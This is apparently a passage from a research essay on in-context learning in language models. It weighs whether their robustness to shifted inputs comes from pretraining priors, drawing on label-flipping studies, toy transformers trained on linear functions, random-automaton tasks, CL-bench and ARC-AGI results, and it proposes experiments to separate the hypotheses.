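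The clear BBQ questions are a similar exception, because demonstrations answered "Cannot be determined" reduced accuracy on them to 13.2%. But accuracy was only 43.2% without demonstrations. A question that is clear to a person may give a model only weak evidence, and *e* depends on the model as much as on the question.

The effect of flipping labels also depends on the task. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), a model writes a hypothesis based on labelled demonstrations and then uses it to classify new cases. Flipping the labels affected nearly half of the predictions about whether hotel reviews were truthful, but few predictions on four other datasets. Pretraining may teach models little about what distinguishes a fake hotel review, which would give the demonstrations more influence.

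### The experiment that would separate the hypotheses

These studies vary the source of the demonstrations, their labels or the test data, but the hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly on how these factors interact. A decisive experiment would test one model with seven prompts on both familiar and shifted data, giving 14 scores for each number of demonstrations. One prompt would be zero-shot, and the other six would pair source or target demonstrations with correct, random or flipped labels.

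The most informative test would be to flip the labels in the demonstrations and then change the data. Suppose a model shown correctly labelled film reviews scores 90% on both film and kettle reviews, but only 10% on film reviews when the demonstration labels are flipped. If it also scores 10% on kettle reviews with the flipped labels, it has learned the reversed mapping from the prompt and applied it to a feature that both domains share, such as sentiment. If it still scores 90% on kettle reviews, the reversal depended on something specific to film reviews, and without it the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining. A model that scores 90% on both kinds of review, whether or not the labels are flipped, is robust because it doesn't follow the demonstration labels.

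The random-label prompts would separate the effect of the texts from that of the labels. If random labels on source texts do worse than random labels on target texts, the mismatch in the texts hurts performance by itself, as we would expect if the model relies on the demonstration shortcut.

Accuracy can stay the same when a prompt corrects some answers and spoils others, so researchers should also measure how often each prompt changes the model's answer. *Contrast Matters* used a measure of this kind, the similarity between a model's outputs with random demonstrations and with none. This similarity rose steadily as models were fine-tuned on prompts with random demonstrations. Such models are robust to badly chosen demonstrations because they make little use of demonstrations, even good ones.

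No published study seems to have run the full design, but several have run parts of it. Yuan and colleagues compared zero-shot, source and target prompts on shifted data, with correct labels only. Krishna Kumar compared zero-shot prompts with correct and flipped demonstrations, without a shift. Min and colleagues combined random labels with mismatched texts, but the texts were random news sentences, not examples of the same task. In one case, GPT-J on multiple-choice questions, this combination did significantly worse than no demonstrations. Another obstacle is that research on the robustness of prompting usually assumes that demonstrations from the right domain are available, according to *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026).

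Wei and colleagues came closest to crossing labels with sources when they tested "foo" and "bar" as labels on two sets of film reviews. They did not flip the labels, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mapping that contradicts the model's prior would also carry over.

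## Tasks that pretraining has not taught

If robustness comes from pretraining, prompted models should fail on tasks they did not learn in pretraining, or at least lose their robustness on them. Testing this requires measuring how much demonstrations improve performance on a new task and how much performance then drops when the inputs shift. Most experiments with new tasks measure only the improvement.

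### Degrees of novelty

A task can be new in one respect and familiar in all the others. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends studying how a model's ability to learn a new task depends on how the task relates to the ones in its training. The table sorts new tasks by what the prompt must supply, with reviews as the example.

| What is new | Example | What the prompt has to supply |
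|---|---|---|
| Label names | Favourable reviews get "bar" | Which name goes with which group |
| A reversed answer | Favourable reviews get "negative" | Enough evidence to outweigh the usual meaning |
| A combination of known steps | Reviews get "bar" if they are favourable and mention the price | Which steps to use and how to combine them |
| The rule or the knowledge itself | Complaints get a code from a company's private manual | The rule, including which details matter |

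Arbitrary and flipped labels are only mildly novel, because the model can still use what it knows about praise and complaint. An unfamiliar instruction can be equally mild. Tong and colleagues mention speakers of Indian English who write "revert" to mean "reply", a use that a model trained on computer code may never have seen. They prove that demonstrations can outweigh an odd instruction if the prompt uses the same one throughout. The instruction then misleads the model by a fixed amount, while each demonstration adds evidence for the intended task. If every demonstration has its own odd instruction, the misleading effects add up too, and more demonstrations may not help. The proof depends on an assumption about how the model generalizes to instructions it has never seen.

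### Proving that a task is new

It is hard to show that a rule was absent from a model's training when the training text includes much of the web. Developers rarely publish that text, and a search for exact wording would miss the same rule in other words. Researchers therefore use tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in training. Kossen and colleagues used private messages from two writers and report that models learned from the prompt to tell the writers apart.

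Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, drew rules at random, which avoids the well-known rules that people tend to write about. Each rule is a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. They concede in a footnote that the rules could still have appeared in training, since there are only 78,786 machines with three states and three symbols. With ten states there would be roughly 10²⁷, far more than any training text could contain.

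Even that guarantee would cover only the exact rule. A model trained on automata textbooks has learned what kinds of rules are likely, and may need little more. Testing a model without the prompt's material has the same limit, because a model that can't already give the answers may still have learned their components in pretraining.

### From specialized to general solutions in toy models

Researchers who train a small model from scratch choose every task it sees, so they know which tasks are new. They often use linear functions, where a task is a list of *d* weights and the answer is the weighted sum of *d* input numbers:

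$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \ldots + w_d x_d$$

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), transformers trained on linear functions learned unseen ones from examples in the prompt, about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. They also performed well when the test input came from a different distribution than the examples, as when the examples are film reviews and the test input is about a kettle. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) found that transformers handled mild shifts better than a simpler kind of network, but that severe shifts weakened in-context learning in both.

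These results show that a model can be robust because it has learned a method for fitting functions to examples. But the model learned that method in training, and every test function belonged to a family it had been trained on. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a related result, that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

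Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied what happens when a model is trained on only part of the family. Their functions took ten input numbers, and they fixed the overall size of the weights, so each function corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained 12 small transformers, each on functions from a cap around the same pole. The narrowest cap reached 15° from the pole, and the widest reached 180°, covering the whole sphere. They then tested each model on functions from the whole sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

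Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new functions inside their cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did equally well everywhere, even on functions almost opposite the pole. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°. The researchers describe the change at the threshold as a transition from a specialized solution to a general one.

The threshold is higher than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface and a 135° cap more than 99%, so the models handled all functions alike only after training on nearly the whole range. Partial generalization began much earlier. Models trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface, did better than expected on distant functions.

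"Expected" here refers to an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior matches the training cap. It gives every function outside the cap zero probability, so at best it can pick the function inside the cap that is closest to the right one. The transformers beat it near the opposite pole because they had not learned the Bayesian solution exactly. The ideal predictor therefore cannot learn a task with zero prior probability, but a trained network might. Xie and colleagues' small models failed on new concepts, but they were trained on only five.

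With only a few examples in the prompt, the models trained on narrow caps beat least squares on functions inside their cap, because their prior made up for the missing examples. Models trained on wide caps did about as well as least squares. A narrow prior therefore improves accuracy on familiar tasks when the prompt has few examples, but reduces it on unfamiliar ones.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training functions, from 4 to 2,048, in a further 480 models. Models that saw few functions memorized them and failed on all others. Models trained on many functions from a narrow cap could handle new functions inside the cap, and those trained on many functions from a wide cap could handle the whole sphere. So both the number and the variety of training tasks matter.

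### Rare tasks and composed tasks

On the Bayesian account, a model needs more demonstrations for a task that was rare in pretraining, so with a fixed number of them it will make more errors. Azizian and Hasan (2026) conclude in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that heavy-tailed pretraining distributions, which leave a fair amount of probability for unusual tasks, make it easier for a model to find the right task when the data shift.

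Suppose each task is a number and the most common task is 0. Under a standard bell curve, a task at 6 is about 66 million times less probable than the one at 0. Under a common heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is only 169 times less probable. If every demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the rare task by 9, a model needs nine demonstrations to prefer that task under the bell curve and three under the t distribution.

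But heavy tails also make it harder to generalize from a limited number of training tasks. In Azizian and Hasan's main result, the bound on generalization error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the bound takes four times as many tasks. The bound holds with less certainty when the tails are heavy. Their experiments cover numerical problems such as predicting random processes, so the trade-off remains a conjecture for real language models. They also report that three 2025 studies of such problems, including one by Goddard and colleagues, found only limited extrapolation to new tasks.

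For new combinations of known steps, Tong and colleagues give a formula for how the errors add up. If a plan has *K* steps and the prompt shows *N* worked examples of each, their bound on the total error is

$$\text{error} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k \right)$$

The exponential term is the risk of mistaking the step for a different one, which falls as examples accumulate. εₖ measures how far the real model departs from the ideal Bayesian predictor on that step. If each of ten steps contributes 2 points from the exponential term and 1 point from εₖ, the bound is 30 points. Unlimited examples would reduce it to 10 if εₖ stayed the same. On this theory, a long new task can fail even when the model has correctly identified every step.

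### Hidden rules in numbers and strings

Wei and colleagues gave large models a task that looks little like ordinary text. The models had to label lists of whole numbers "foo" or "bar" depending on whether a weighted sum passed a threshold. For two numbers *x* and *y*, "foo" might mean that 3*x* + 5*y* is greater than 4,000. They chose the weights at random, so the exact rule is unlikely to have appeared in pretraining. Code-davinci-002 did better than guessing on lists of up to 64 numbers, while smaller Codex models failed with 16. All sizes of PaLM did better than guessing on lists of 8, with little difference between them.

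This is good evidence that models can use demonstrations to perform a mapping that pretraining didn't teach, but they may not have worked out the weights. Lists that are close together usually fall on the same side of the threshold, so a model could do better than guessing by copying the label of the most similar demonstration.

Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison explicit. In one of their tasks, a random three-state machine writes a 0 or a 1 after every symbol. If the rule were "write 1 when the number of *a*'s so far is even", the sequence would begin a0b0a1c1. The model sees 30 symbols and every output except the last, which it has to predict. A simple program scored 91.1% by looking up earlier occurrences of the last three characters and repeating what usually followed them. A brute-force search through all the three-state machines that fit the sequence scored 96.4%. The table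 shows how four language models scored with only the sequence, and with a prompt that also described the kind of rule.

| Model | Sequence only | Told it is a three-state machine | Same rule as a word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 67.8 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 86.1 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 96.6 |

With only the sequence, all four models did worse than the lookup program, and GPT-5 did no better than open models with about 8 billion weights. The description didn't help GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it raised o3-mini by 11 to 18 points and GPT-5 by 13, to about the level of the brute-force search. The word problem describes a house whose rooms have red or green walls and portals to other rooms, so solving it doesn't require knowing the term "three-state machine".

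The description contained no information about the particular machine. The sequence already contained the necessary information, but GPT-5 had evidently not considered the right family of rules. In the Bayesian account, a model's prior determines which rules are worth testing, but here a sentence in the prompt did so instead. So a model can fail on a new rule because its prior is too broad or favors other rules, even if it could learn the rule.

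This explanation doesn't cover all of the results. In another task, models saw 30 strings that a random machine accepts and had to complete a new one. The formal description lowered GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 66.0%. The word problem raised it to 87.5%, still below the lookup program's 89.6%. Gupta and colleagues tested most of the commercial models on only 30 machines, which leaves margins of error of several points.

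### Learning from a hundred examples, then shifting the inputs

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, comes closest to making both measurements. He used nine problems, mostly yes-or-no questions about strings, such as whether a string contains an even number of zeros or whether one half is the other half reversed. The strings consisted of arbitrary symbols wherever possible, so that models would have to learn from the examples. The problems themselves are well known in computer science, which makes them less novel than random machines. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and some of them also described the problem in words.

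De Wynter adapts a standard definition of learning from learning theory, under which a system has learned a task if its error will very probably stay low on new cases. He emphasizes that this has to hold whatever distribution the new cases come from. Under this definition, robustness is a sign that a model has learned the task, whereas the pretraining explanation treats it as a sign that the model has learned little from its prompt.

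The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked on average at 50 to 100, many more than most few-shot studies use. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models with whichever prompt worked best, alongside that of the best conventional classifier. Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the cases, a system that learned the rule could score at most 95%.

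| Problem | Language models | Conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain a given pattern? | 94 | 87 |
| Does a vending machine's balance add up? | 81 | 84 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 95 |
| Does a series of stack operations give this result? | 73 | 72 |
| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 61 | 72 |

The comparison favours the conventional classifiers, which could learn from 2,000 labelled cases, while the language models saw at most 100. Still, the language models learned some of these rules very well and others hardly at all, even when the rules were formally similar.

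In one test, de Wynter replaced the description of the problem with random words. Accuracy started low but came close to that of the proper description as examples were added to the prompt. So with enough examples, the models learned the rule from them and didn't need an instruction that identified a task they already knew.

De Wynter shifted the inputs by changing the probabilities in the program that generated the strings. Accuracy fell as the shift grew. On average, the decline was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its steps, and more than three times as steep as for prompts containing only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

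The results support a weaker conclusion. For most kinds of prompt, average accuracy varied by only about one point across the levels of shift. Accuracy fell more steeply for chain-of-thought prompts, but the decline varied greatly from case to case. De Wynter also counted answers in the wrong format as errors. When he separated these from wrong labels, the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to see, so some of it may come from badly formatted answers.

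The small losses don't prove robustness either. With examples alone, average accuracy over all prompt lengths was between 28% and 50%, depending on the model, which is no better than guessing on most of these problems. A model that hasn't learned a rule has no accuracy above chance to lose when the inputs change. The averages combine such cases with prompts that taught the rule, and only the prompts that taught it could show whether a learned rule still works on changed inputs.

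Some researchers attribute in-context learning to memorizing vast amounts of text, and others to a general symbolic procedure. *Illusion or Algorithm?*, published in 2025, examines this dispute using versions of the Pythia models saved at different stages of pretraining, so that the amount of text each version was trained on is known. It concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorization but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. The uneven results on strings suggest roughly the same.

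### New knowledge in documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most demanding kind of novelty, where the knowledge itself is new, and uses documents instead of demonstrations. Experts prepared 500 sets of material with 1,899 tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some real material, for example by changing scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure and very recent sources. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

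Given the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks in CL-bench. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. It scored 23.7% to 25.3% on tasks where the documents state the rules, procedures or facts. It did worst, at 18.1%, on tasks where a model has to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, which are the CL-bench tasks most like learning from demonstrations. The ten models averaged about 12% on these tasks.

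Strict marking lowers the scores. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about 25% of the tasks. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting requirement, and 55% ignored something in the documents, with some doing both. Some failures may therefore come from overlooking stated requirements rather than from being unable to learn a new rule.

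*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of the criteria back to their sources. It attributes 71.6% to explicit statements in the task or the documents and only 2.0% to implicit examples. CL-bench therefore mostly tests the ability to apply long written instructions, and its low scores are weak evidence about whether demonstrations can teach a new rule. The same study found that twelve methods designed to improve learning from documents gave limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

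There are few newer results. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench* (2026) lists Tencent's Hy3 at 23.8%, about the same as GPT-5.1, but it ranks only three models, none from the labs with the strongest systems.

### Puzzles that can be solved from a few examples

ARC-AGI-2 is closer to few-shot prompting. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The organization ARC Prize designs the puzzles to be new but builds them from elementary ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, so most of the novelty is in how these ideas are combined.

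According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0% fourteen months earlier, in May 2025. The prediction that prompting fails on new tasks would have looked well supported in 2025, but it no longer holds for this kind of task, unless the puzzles have become familiar to the models.

Longer reasoning could explain part of the rise. A model that writes out candidate rules can check them against the examples and discard those that don't fit, which a model answering immediately cannot do. But o3 already reasoned at length, and the available comparisons within a single model show small effects. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at a lower reasoning setting, 2.1 points below its score at the highest setting. On CL-bench, more reasoning raised GPT-5.1 from 21.2% to 23.7% and made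 little difference to GPT-5.2. On the random machines, asking GPT-5 to reason step by step didn't help until the prompt described the kind of rule, which suggests that reasoning helps most when a model knows what sort of rule to look for.

Training on similar puzzles could supply that knowledge. ARC Prize publishes many practice puzzles, and a developer could generate any number of variations. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorizing their answers, but not from learning which kinds of rules the designers tend to use. Such training might work as it did in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, where broad practice on some tasks in a family could extend to the others. Developers don't publish enough about their training data to show how much of the gain came from such practice and how much from better general reasoning.

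ARC-AGI-3 offers a partial check because it replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover by acting. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, the highest of any model at the time but far below its score on ARC-AGI-2. The gap could exist because practice on grid puzzles raised the ARC-AGI-2 score, or because exploration is harder than inferring a rule from finished examples.

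### What remains of the prediction

Prompted models can do some tasks that are absent from pretraining. In 2023, code-davinci-002 could classify lists of numbers by a random rule, and recent models solve most unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

A narrower version is still plausible. Pretraining, and the training after it, may determine which kinds of rule a model considers, while the demonstrations determine which particular rule it applies. GPT-5's improvement on the random machines and the transition in the toy models are both consistent with this. If so, a model should do badly when the whole family of rules is unfamiliar and the prompt doesn't describe it. The private messages that Kossen and colleagues used don't test this prediction, because telling people apart by their style is a familiar task even when the writers are unknown.

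The claim about robustness is harder to settle. To handle inputs that look nothing like the examples, a model has to find the right rule rather than copy from the nearest example. Some ARC puzzles require this, because the test grid can differ in size or layout from the examples. But each puzzle has its own rule, and the benchmark doesn't include an easier test grid for comparison, so its scores can't show how much accuracy drops when the test input looks less like the examples.

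Researchers could measure this directly with random machines. They could prompt a model with sequences in which one symbol rarely appears, then test it on sequences full of that symbol, with and without a description of the rule family. If accuracy started high and stayed high even without the description, the robustness could not come from prior knowledge of the particular rule, since the model would have learned the rule from the prompt. If accuracy stayed high only with the description, the model's robustness to the shift would depend on knowing what kind of rule to expect.
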